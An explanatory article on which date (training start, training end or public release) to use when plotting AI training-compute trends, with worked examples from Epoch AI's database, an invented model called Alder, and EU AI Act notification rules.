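# Dating training runs in compute trend analysis: training start, training end or public release

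## What a compute trend plots, and the dates in a model's history

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. To study how fast it grows, researchers plot each model's training compute against a date. A line fitted through the points gives the growth rate, the factor by which training compute multiplies in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, that rate has been 5x per year since 2020 for frontier language models, those with the most training compute at their date. Many published trends use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of more than 3,500 AI models.

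Arguments about these charts mostly concern the vertical axis, because compute figures are often estimates, but the horizontal axis has a problem too. Almost every model has a well-known date, which is usually the day the developer published, announced or released it. Training had ended by then, often several months earlier.

### Counting the operations

A language model such as GPT-4 is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. The first and most general stage is pretraining. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model for use and include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, with a start and an end. Its size is the number of floating-point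 operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single addition or multiplication.

Where a developer does not publish the total, outsiders work it out, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two main ways of doing so. One is to count the operations. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and passing the error back takes about four more, so that

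training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice, which is typically 30–50% in large runs.

Epoch AI applies both methods to Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. The two estimates differ by less than 10%. Few models can be checked this closely. Epoch's "Confident" grade means only that a figure is right within a factor of 3 either way. Its GPT-4 estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and is graded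 "Speculative", with a margin of about a factor of 30.

The total covers the model's pretraining and fine-tuning, but not everything else the developer computed along the way. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending, for instance, separates the final training run, which produced the released model, from the experimental runs that prepared for it. The case for plotting compute per model goes back to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that made this kind of chart familiar. OpenAI also considered plotting the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, but rejected both because the compute used to train one model is most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

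### From points to a growth rate

The figures vary too widely to show on an ordinary axis. In Epoch AI's chart of notable models since 2010, the smallest took less than 10¹⁴ FLOP to train and the largest, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. If the chart had an ordinary axis one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3, a very large model for 2020, would be six tenths of a millimetre from the bottom, and AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, would be about a nanometre from it. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same height, so all three models are visible and growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line.

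A log-linear fit is the search for that line. With C for training compute and t for the date in years, it takes the form

log₁₀ C = a + b·t,

and the usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. The slope b is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Two conversions follow from it:

growth rate g = 10^b, and doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g.

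For g = 5, the slope is log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months. "5x per year", "0.7 orders of magnitude per year" and "doubling every 5.2 months" therefore describe the same growth rate, and papers use them interchangeably. In 2018, OpenAI reported a doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly 10x per year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger collection of 123 systems and found a doubling about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months (4x per year) afterwards. Epoch's regression on the 428 notable models in its chart gives 4.7x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline above the chart gives 4.4x.

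Least squares on vertical distances treats the dates as exact and assumes that all the error is in the compute figures. The assumptions Epoch lists under its chart are consistent with this, because they cover noise and bias in the compute estimates but not errors in the dates.

The fitted line can also be used to project a model's compute forward by n years, by multiplying it by g to the power n. Epoch AI did this in 2024 to test its growth rates. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and was released in late May 2020, and GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later, in March 2023. If compute had grown 4x per year over that time, the largest model would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5x per year it would have taken 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, between the two. Both dates in this calculation are when OpenAI released the models, not when it trained them.

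### Nine dates for one model

An invented model, Alder, illustrates the gap. Its developer fills a data centre with 48,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and pretrains Alder on all of them for 120 days at 40% utilization. Pretraining therefore takes 48,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 120 × 86,400 seconds, or 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Post-training adds a few per cent, little enough to ignore here. The table lists the stages of Alder's history, from the data centre to the technical paper. Its last column converts the time between each stage and general release into compute, on a trend of 5x per year.

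| Event | Date | Do outsiders normally see it? | Distance from general release | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 15 Dec 2024 | Sometimes, roughly | 12 months before | 5.0 |
| Pretraining starts | 15 Jan 2025 | Rarely | 11 months before | 4.4 |
| Pretraining ends | 15 May 2025 | Rarely | 7 months before | 2.6 |
| Post-training ends | 15 Aug 2025 | Rarely | 4 months before | 1.7 |
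| Staff use begins | 15 Sep 2025 | Rarely | 3 months before | 1.5 |
| Announcement | 15 Oct 2025 | Yes, to the day | 2 months before | 1.3 |
| Limited preview | 15 Nov 2025 | Usually | 1 month before | 1.1 |
| General release | 15 Dec 2025 | Yes, to the day | – | 1.0 |
| Technical paper | 15 Feb 2026 | Yes, if there is one | 2 months after | 1.3, the other way |

Nearly all the computing took place between the second and third rows, but nearly all the events the public can date with confidence are in the last four. Epoch's database of real models has the same gap. It gives a publication date, which can be the date of a paper, an announcement or a release, for 3,718 of its 3,731 entries, but a training time for only 558 (15%). That training time is only a duration, and the database has no column for the day a run started or ended. Llama 2-70B, for example, trained for 1,728 hours (72 days),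 which could have been at any time before its release in July 2023.

Some evidence about the early rows is public. Satellite images of a data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, helped Epoch estimate how many chips OpenAI used for its model GPT-4.5. Developers also disclose dates, either by accident or for their own reasons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, dates the start of staff use to 24 February 2026, because Anthropic had held a 24-hour safety review before allowing the model on internal systems. The card also describes pretraining and then substantial post-training, but dates neither. It was itself dated 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff use began.

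Real histories are also less orderly than Alder's. Anthropic's staff received a first early version of Mythos Preview in February, so staff use may well have begun before training ended. The row for general release would stay empty, since Anthropic decided against one and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The "release date" of such a model could mean the day the partners got access, or the term might not apply.

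The phrase "when the model was trained" is also imprecise. Alder's pretraining lasted four months, and half of its operations were complete by the middle of March 2025, nine months before general release. The training end date is a convenient single day to use instead, as long as it is given with the stage that ended. Alder's release lag, the time from training end date to public release, is seven months measured from the end of pretraining and four months measured from the end of post-training. Epoch attributes the growth in compute to longer training, more chips and better chips, so one cannot subtract the same run length for every model.

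### What seven months are worth

The developer of Alder spent the compute in the first half of 2025, and a chart that goes by general release plots the point in December. On a rising trend, such a displacement to the right has an exact equivalent in the vertical direction:

factor = g^(months / 12), which is the same as 2^(months / doubling time).

Seven months separate the end of pretraining from general release. At a growth rate of 5x per year, or one doubling about every 5.2 months, compute grows by a factor of 5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6 in that time.

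Suppose Alder's training compute was exactly typical of the frontier when its pretraining ended in mid-May 2025, so that a trend line drawn by training dates passes through 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that point. By mid-December, when Alder was released, the same line reaches 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who plots Alder at its release date against that line will find that it has about two fifths of the expected compute, and may wrongly conclude that its developer has fallen behind.

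A month matters more when the trend is faster. The same seven months would correspond to a factor of 4.2 in compute at the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018, but less than 1.3 at the 21-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period before 2010. Approximate dates are therefore good enough for that earlier period.

To estimate what OpenAI spent in 2024 on training the models it released, Epoch AI counted models released from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, rather than those released in calendar 2024. It called this shift a rough heuristic for the delay between training and release. Without the shift, the estimate would have left out its largest item, GPT-4.5, which probably trained from May to September 2024 but appears on Epoch's trend chart at 27 February 2025. Epoch estimates that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days. The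 gap between September and the release is five to six months, during which a trend of 5x per year grows by a factor of about 2.

A factor of 2 or 2.6 is within the threefold margin that Epoch allows its best compute figures, but errors in dates don't cancel as errors in compute do. A compute estimate can be too high or too low, so over many models the errors partly cancel. A release date is almost always too late, because developers seldom release a model before they have trained it. If every date were late by the same amount, the fitted line would shift to the right and keep its slope. Real lags differ from model to model and can lengthen or shorten over the years, so the slope can change too.

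## Which date answers which question

Whether a release date is too late depends on what the trend is for. Estimating what developers spent on computing in 2025 requires knowing the months in which the chips ran. The release date is the right one for finding when the public could first use a model of Alder's size, because a training date would be months too early.

### Spending and hardware

A training run uses the chips and the budget that its developer has while the run lasts, so a trend in spending or hardware needs a date inside the run. The start date suits questions about hardware, because the developer has to begin with the chips it has that day. The midpoint suits questions about spending. If the chips run at a steady speed, half of the operations and about half of the running cost fall on either side of it:

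midpoint = training start date + run length / 2.

If compute grows 5x per year, moving Alder's date from the start of pretraining to its midpoint changes the compute expected on the trend by a factor of 1.3, while moving it from the midpoint to general release changes it by a factor of 3.3. For this purpose, a training date that is off by a month or two is still better than an exact release date.

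Yearly totals are more accurate if the cost of a run that spans two years is split by days. A 120-day run that starts on 1 November has 61 days in the first year and 59 in the second, but the midpoint rule would assign its whole cost to the first year because its midpoint falls at the very end of December. A trend in capital spending should go by the date the chips were bought, which comes before the run, because the purchase price differs from the cost of the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the final training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and energy.

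Cottier and colleagues use more than one date. Their main method values the chips at the start of training, assuming that a chip loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value per year, so that after one year it is worth 72% of its price. Their alternative method uses cloud rental prices from around each model's publication date, and their charts also plot costs against publication date. Using different dates has little effect on the growth rate of 2.4x per year, which Cottier and colleagues found to be similar when they varied the training start date within reasonable limits. Alder, for example, was released 11 months after its training started, so an analyst who used the release date in the formula would value the chips at 10^(−0.14 × 11/12), or 74%, of the correct figure. An error of about a quarter is small compared with growth of 2.4x per year.

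The choice of date matters more when someone reads a calendar year off the trend line. The paper projects that by the start of 2027 the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train. The projection starts from GPT-4's publication in March 2023, so the projected date is also an announcement date. The developer would have spent the money in 2026 or earlier.

Combining chip trends with model trends also requires dating both by the same event. Nvidia's H100 chip became available in September 2022, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts by model release date, dates it to July 2023. The ten-month difference is the average delay between a chip becoming available and the publication of models trained on it, across four generations of Nvidia chips in Epoch's data.

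### When a capability first existed

A model has its abilities once training ends, whether or not anybody outside the company can use it. The best date for a capability is therefore the end of training, including post-training. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

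Even the training end date can be later than the date a capability first appeared. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and a growing number of employees used them. Some of the finished model's abilities must have existed in those snapshots, so the training end date is the latest date a capability could have first appeared.

The difference matters in practice if developers use their best models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because what a company does with a model internally affects which products come out later, and when. In that case, a chart of release dates would show a capability only after it had begun to have effects.

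Some models may also never be released. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small and the answers are predictions, but one participant described a plausible route. A company trains a large base model, keeps it, and distils it (trains smaller models to imitate it) into the cheaper ones that it sells. Only the smaller models would then have release dates.

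### What people outside the developer can use

The release date is the correct one for questions about the public, competitors and academic researchers, because they cannot use a model until they have access to it. One such question is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the most capable open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

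Four months is the right figure for a person deciding which kind of model to use. It is less good as a measure of how far one group of developers is behind another, because the two groups may wait for different lengths of time before they release. The correction is

gap in training end dates = gap in release dates + closed release lag − open release lag.

Suppose closed developers release a model six months after training ends, and open developers release theirs after two months. If an open model comes out four months after a closed one, it finished training eight months after the closed one did.

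Release dates are also the best basis for predicting the next release. They already include the usual lag between the end of training and release, so an analyst can extend the fitted line to estimate when a model of a given size should come out. A line fitted to training end dates predicts when the next big run will finish, and the analyst still has to add the lag to get a release date. Either release prediction fails if developers change how long they wait before releasing a model.

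"Release" still needs a definition. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered hosted access the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. It recommends at least 64 accelerators (AI chips) to run the model, so many people who can download K3 cannot run it on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which gives this example, recommends recording separate dates for announcement, hosted availability, weight availability and deployment by particular groups of users. Compute grows by about 5% in eleven days, which is too small a difference to notice on a trend, but the delay matters to a researcher who needs the weights.

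### Models above a legal threshold

Some laws apply to models above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

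| Released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The Epoch forecast that shifted the H100 projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528 models. Like Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI counts releases. It acknowledges that models are released some time after they are trained, and that its count omits models outsiders never hear about.

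A count by training end date would be higher at any given moment. If the average release lag were six months, the models trained by the end of 2026 would be those released by the middle of 2027. Taking the midpoint between the medians for 2026 and 2027 gives about 97 models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 77, and about 35 above 10²⁶ instead of 24. The relative difference is bigger at the higher threshold because the count there is growing faster.

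The count a regulator needs depends on the event that triggers the duty. For notification, the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which has the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that developers should estimate a large pretraining run's total compute before starting it, since they allocate chips in advance. The two weeks therefore begin when the developer knows from this estimate that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, usually before training starts, or on the day of crossing if the developer did not foresee it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will follow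 them when it enforces the Act.

Suppose a developer repeats Alder's run and release exactly one year later, when the duties are in force. The developer calculates the run's total compute on 10 December 2025 and must notify the Commission by 24 December. Training starts on 15 January 2026 and uses 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day, so the model crosses the threshold after six days, on 21 January. The general release is on 15 December 2026. Forecasts based on release dates would first include this model almost a year after the Commission was notified.

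Other duties under the Act depend on other dates. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pretraining run. They must also prepare technical documentation for models they place on the market, which means making them available in the EU for the first time. The date a model is placed on the market also determines when older models have to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

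The date a model is placed on the EU market is close to its public release date for most models, but the two can differ. A developer can launch outside the EU first. It may also place a model on the market without any public release, because the European Commission counts use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides of how far the EU AI Act covers purely internal use, and considers the question open. California's SB 53 is more explicit. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so the relevant date under that law is the first day staff use the model.

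Kumar and Manning warn against reading their totals as the number of models the law covers. For example, models offered only in China would not count in the EU, while companies that modify other developers' models might add to the total. Counting models by release date also underestimates how many notifications a regulator should expect by a given day.

### The case for and against release dates

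Most analysts use release dates for all of these purposes because they are public, usually exact to the day, and on record for nearly every model. Two analysts who start from the same list of models will get the same chart, and a critic can check each point. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI treated release dates as "observed without uncertainty", which left only the capability scores as a source of error.

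Release dates also allow a chart to use the same rule for every developer. Training dates come mostly from developers that choose to disclose them, and a chart limited to those developers would omit many of the largest models. Filling the gaps with release dates would be worse in some ways, because it would shift models with disclosed training dates several months earlier relative to the others, for reasons unrelated to compute.

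However, a release date is a business decision. According to the same Epoch page, leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". The same reasons can also delay a release. If a company keeps a finished model back for an extra three months, a reader of the chart cannot tell the delay from slower growth in compute. Dating by release is also inconsistent, because companies' releases range from a preview for selected customers to a file that anyone can download.

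For a trend over many years, the practical advantages of release dates outweigh the months of error they introduce. They are a poor basis for claims about a single model, a single year or the newest points on a chart, because one delayed launch can determine the result. For those claims, even a rough training date is better if the question is about training.

| Question | Best date | Acceptable substitute | Main risk |
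|---|---|---|---|
| How much did developers spend on training in a given year? | Midpoint of the run, or cost split by days | Release date minus a typical lag and half a typical run | Costs land in the wrong year |
| What hardware did the largest runs use? | Training start date | Release date minus a typical lag and a full run | The analyst assumes chips that arrived after the run began |
| When did a capability first exist? | End of post-training | First documented staff use | Snapshots had it earlier, and unreleased models are missing |
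| What can outsiders use? | Release date for the kind of access in question | Announcement date, if access began the same day | Announcement, hosted access and weights have different dates |
| When will the next model of a given size come out? | Release date | Publication date | Developers change how long they wait |
| When must a developer notify the EU? | Day it knows the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, or day of crossing if unforeseen | Training start date | Counts by release are months late and omit unreleased models |
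| When do the EU's market duties begin? | First availability in the EU | General release date | The EU launch comes later, or internal use counts |

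## How the main datasets date models

Whichever kind of date analysts prefer, they can use only the dates that someone has recorded. Most published compute trends rely on the results OpenAI selected for its 2018 analysis, the systems Sevilla and colleagues collected in 2022, or Epoch AI's database. In each case, the researchers explain their compute estimates in detail but say much less about their dates.

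### Dates taken from papers

OpenAI gives no rule for dating a model, although it published worked calculations for its compute figures. For AlexNet, it estimated 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from chips and training time, and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations. It also confirmed most of its figures with the researchers who had trained the models, but does not mention asking them when the training took place.

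OpenAI states no rule for dating results, but it lists six that needed little compute and labels each with a month. It labels the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, 6/2017, and the Adam optimizer, a widely used training method, 12/2014. Both papers first appeared online in those months, so OpenAI probably dated its other results by when their papers appeared too.

At that time, it made little difference whether a model was dated by the start or the end of its training run. OpenAI gives the hardware and training time for nine models, whose runs lasted between 4 and 30 days, with a median of 10. Researchers spent most of the gap between training and publication analysing their results and writing them up. That gap could still matter, because at OpenAI's trend of 10x per year, compute grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months.

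Sevilla and colleagues label the horizontal axis of their charts "Publication date" without defining the term, and a paper can have more than one publication date. Their bibliography dates the Transformer paper to December 2017, the month of its conference presentation, which is six months later than OpenAI's label. They date AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, to December 2017 in a table and to December 2018 in the text above it. The later date may be a slip, but a preprint appeared in December 2017 and the journal article in December 2018.

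"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" seems to give one model a date earlier than its publication. It begins a new trend of large-scale models in September 2015 with AlphaGo Fan, an early version of DeepMind's Go program, but the AlphaGo paper it cites is from January 2016. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and DeepMind did not announce the result until the paper came out. The 2015 date is closer to the training than the publication date would be, but it follows a different rule from the rest of the chart.

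The limitations appendix of the same paper discusses errors in the compute estimates, mistakes in calculation, the small sample and bias in the choice of systems, but not the time between training and publication. Sevilla and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by refitting the trends to 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplying each compute figure by a random factor between ½ and 2. They did not vary the dates, so the intervals do not account for this delay either.

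A wrong date can also change the compute estimate. In a summary of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues say that when they could not find out which chip a group had used, they often guessed it from the year of publication. Suppose a group trains a model on Nvidia's V100 chips in early 2020 and publishes at the end of the year. An analyst might assume that the group used the A100, which Nvidia released in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues' hardware data list a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 125 trillion for the V100, so the compute estimate would be 2.5 times too high. On a trend that doubles every six months, a factor of 2.5 equals about eight months of growth. The late date moves the point to the right and the wrong chip moves it up by a similar amount, so the point could end up close to the trend line and the error could go unnoticed.

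### Epoch AI's date field

Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, who warned that most of the systems in it came from academic publications and that they had less data on closed commercial ones. The database has since grown to include commercial models that have no paper, but its date column is still called "Publication date".

*Records*, the list of fields in Epoch AI's database, defines a model's date as "the publication, announcement, or release date of the model". If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. The *Epoch Database Guide*, a manual for contributors last edited in February 2024, states these rules in the same wording, and the database's *Changelog*, with entries from June 2024 to July 2025, mentions no change to them.

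The table shows how many entries have a value in each field relevant to dating a run, based on counts in the current field list.

| Field | Entries with a value, out of 3,731 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3,718 | 99.7% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |
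| Training start date | No such field | – |
| Training end date | No such field | – |

The first row differs from the others partly because of policy. Under the 2024 guide, contributors had to supply only a name and a publication date, and reviewers could not accept an entry without both. Training time was optional, to be entered "if reported". When Epoch AI studied how long training runs last, it found durations for only 38 of the frontier language models released after 2020.

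Even a recorded training time cannot date a run without a start or end date, because it is only a duration. It also covers every phase of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it does not show when pretraining stopped and post-training began.

When only the month is known, entering the 15th makes a date wrong by at most 16 days, in which time compute growing 5x per year rises by 7%. When only the year is known, entering 1 July can make the date wrong by up to six months in either direction, a factor of 2.2 at the same growth rate. The models for which Epoch knows only the year are probably mostly old, and before 2010 compute grew by a factor of only 1.2 in six months. The error matters more for recent models, so a 1 July date on one of them is worth checking.

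The database has no field that marks a date as filled in. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a third-party copy of the database, lists the columns of the downloadable file, which include notes on parameters, compute, dataset size and training time but none on the publication date. DataHub counts about 21,000 entries, several times Epoch's own count, so its page is useful only as a list of columns. A user can still estimate how common filled-in dates are. If models came out evenly through the year, about 122 of the 3,718 dates would fall on the 15th of a month and about 10 on 1 July. Any large excess would consist mostly of filled-in dates.

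### Three kinds of event in one column

Alder's announcement, general release and technical paper all fit Epoch's definition, which does not rank the events or specify the earliest. Two careful contributors could therefore enter dates as far apart as October 2025 and February 2026. Over those four months, compute growing at 5x per year increases by a factor of 1.7. Epoch's worked example, which dates Llama 2-70B to 18 July 2023, does not show which event takes priority, because Meta announced the model, released its weights and published its paper on that same day.

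The broad definition makes the column nearly complete. Epoch labels models that the public cannot use as unreleased, and a column for release dates alone would be empty for them. Many academic models are published only as a paper, and some commercial models launch without one.

The disadvantage of publication dates is that the delay after training ends varies between models. Suppose a university group and a company finish training equally large models on the same day. The university group posts a paper two months later, while the company spends six months on safety tests and product work before launch. A chart by publication date places the company's model four months after the university's, so it appears to have 1.7 times less compute than the trend would predict from the university's model. The average delay also depends on the mix of papers and launches, which has changed as companies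 have trained more of the largest models and published less about them.

Users can check which event a date refers to, because 99% of entries link to a source. Epoch prefers to link to a paper or technical report, and uses an announcement or news article if there is neither. Checking thousands of links would take too long for most projects, but Epoch currently flags only 138 models as frontier models, and an analyst could check those in a day or two.

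DataHub describes the column more briefly than Epoch does, as "Date the model was published or released". Someone who downloads the data from DataHub would not learn that some of the dates may be announcement dates.

The fields in a fine-tuned model's record can refer to different training runs. Epoch names a base model, the existing model that a developer trained further, in 709 entries. It defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but leaves the base model's training out of the training time if that model was already published. Suppose another company fine-tunes Alder for two weeks and releases the result on 15 December 2026. The record would show slightly more than 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a training time of 336 hours and a date 19 months after Alder's pretraining ended. An analyst who subtracted the training time from the date would get 1 December 2026 and might mistake it for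 the day all that computing began. To avoid counting the same costs twice, Cottier and colleagues left out fine-tuned versions of models that the database lists separately, which also avoids this error.

The choice of version also affects the date. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules for adding models, favors the version with the most compute when a developer has trained several sizes or saved several snapshots. If a company releases a small model in March and the largest of the same family in September, the family's main entry has the September date. According to the same page, Epoch adds the most prominent models within days of release but may take months to add others, so the most recent part of any download is incomplete.

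### Corrections made outside the database

Researchers who need training dates often estimate them from publication dates. Cottier and colleagues needed a start date for each run to value its chips. They knew the real training dates in a few cases, and otherwise used

training start ≈ publication date − training time − 60 days.

The 60 days represent the time a developer spends evaluating the model and writing the paper. Where the training time was unknown, the estimate uses the median of the known values in the dataset, about 33 days, which puts the start of training 93 days before publication.

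The formula uses Alder's release date and 120-day pretraining run to estimate a start date of 18 June 2025, five months after the true date of 15 January. If the length of the run were unknown, the estimate would be 13 September, when Alder's staff were about to start using the finished model. The formula would also have been wrong for GPT-4. Counting back 60 days from its release in March 2023 puts the end of training in January 2023, but Cottier and colleagues knew from OpenAI's technical report that training had finished in August 2022, so they used that date.

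They tested the formula by moving the start date 15 days later and 60 days earlier, giving a gap of 45 to 120 days between the end of training and publication. They also changed the assumed delivery time of the chips in these tests. The cost estimates fell by 4% on average in one test and rose by 10% in the other, so a month or two makes little difference. GPT-4's gap of about seven months is well outside the tested range, so the tests don't show that the formula works for models with similarly long delays.

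The same paper dates cloud prices differently. To find the price a developer would have paid, Cottier and colleagues again subtracted the training time and two months from the publication date, but here the two months cover preparation before training, which leaves no time between the end of training and publication. They call the two months an educated guess and say the choice had little effect because they had few prices and those changed slowly.

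Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a fixed delay of one quarter between compute spending and model release, as Epoch had done for OpenAI. They compare what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Both companies had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu match spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025.

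Because the window covers a whole year, the estimated delay can be well off without changing which models are counted. If MiniMax had trained Alder, for example, its pretraining from January to May 2025 would fall inside the spending window and its release in December inside the release window, although the two are much more than a quarter apart. But a model on GPT-4.5's probable schedule would be trained from May to September 2024, before the spending window, and released in February 2025, so its cost would be counted with those of the 2025 models. The share of spending that went to final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimate at 22.6% for MiniMax, would then be too high.

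### Other charts and trackers

Many readers see Epoch's dates without visiting its database. Our World in Data's interactive chart, *Notable AI models*, uses the data that Epoch had published by 26 November 2026. The only processing that Our World in Data describes for the compute figures is sorting them into those that developers reported and those that Epoch estimated. It does not describe any change to the dates, so its chart appears to inherit them along with their fill-in rules and mixed events. The 2024 guide also lists *The Economist* among the publications that have used the data. If charts from Epoch, Our World in Data and a newspaper all show a jump in the same month, their agreement does not confirm the date, because all of them may have taken it from one entry.

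METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, collects its own data and dates models by their public release. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. METR publishes a result only once the model is public, so its chart shows when abilities became available to the public rather than when developers first had them.

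METR adds results later still, because a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks and METR does not have the capacity to test every model at once. It added DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024, in June 2025. Anyone who copied the date of that update would date the model about six months after its release. METR has also added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had no general release and so has no obvious place on a chart by release date.

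A few trackers do separate the events. The website LifeArchitect has a page on GPT-4 by its founder, Thompson (2023), which gives four dates:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the training data | September 2021 |
| Start of training | May 2022 |
| End of training | August 2022 |
| Public release | 14 March 2023 |

This layout suits compute trends better than Epoch's single column, and it also prevents the common mistake of confusing the training data cutoff with the dates of training. A model has seen little or no text from after its cutoff, which in GPT-4's case came eight months before training started. Readers can infer from the cutoff only that training did not end before it.

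Thompson's page is a secondary source that combines OpenAI's own statements with news reports and leaks. Thompson infers the end date from OpenAI's technical report, which mentions eight months of safety work before the launch. Thompson counts those months from August to March inclusive, but subtracting eight full months from 14 March gives mid-July. Cottier and colleagues cite the same report for their August date, so the two sources are not independent. The start date has even weaker support. According to a leak reproduced on the page, the run took 90 to 100 days, which would fit a start in May and an end in August, but Thompson gives no source for May 2022.

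## Finding out when a model was trained

None of the main datasets records when training runs started or ended, so an analyst who needs a training date has to infer it from other evidence. The first step is to choose whether to date the start of pretraining, the end of pretraining or the end of post-training. Two correct pieces of evidence can seem to contradict each other if one is about pretraining and the other is about reinforcement learning several months later.

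Each piece of evidence then gives a lower limit for the event (it cannot have happened earlier), an upper limit (it cannot have happened later), or both. They combine by a simple rule:

earliest date = the latest of the lower limits; latest date = the earliest of the upper limits.

If the earliest possible date falls after the latest possible date, at least one piece of evidence is wrong or concerns another event. The end of training can never be later than the release date.

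### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how directly they concern training. Lower-ranked evidence can still give the tightest limit on when a particular model was trained.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's dated statement in a paper, model card or system card | Start and end | Often unclear which stage it covers |
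| 2 | Training logs of an open model | Start and end of each phase, to the minute | Restarts and abandoned phases |
| 3 | Dated remark by an executive | Latest end, if the remark is that a stage is over; latest start and earliest end, if it is under way | Usually secondhand |
| 4 | Opening date of the cluster | Earliest start of the stage that ran there | Clusters can open in parts |
| 5 | Start of outside testing | Usually the latest end of pretraining | Often only days or weeks before release |
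| 6 | Training data cutoff | Earliest end of the stage that used the data | Can be months before training even starts |

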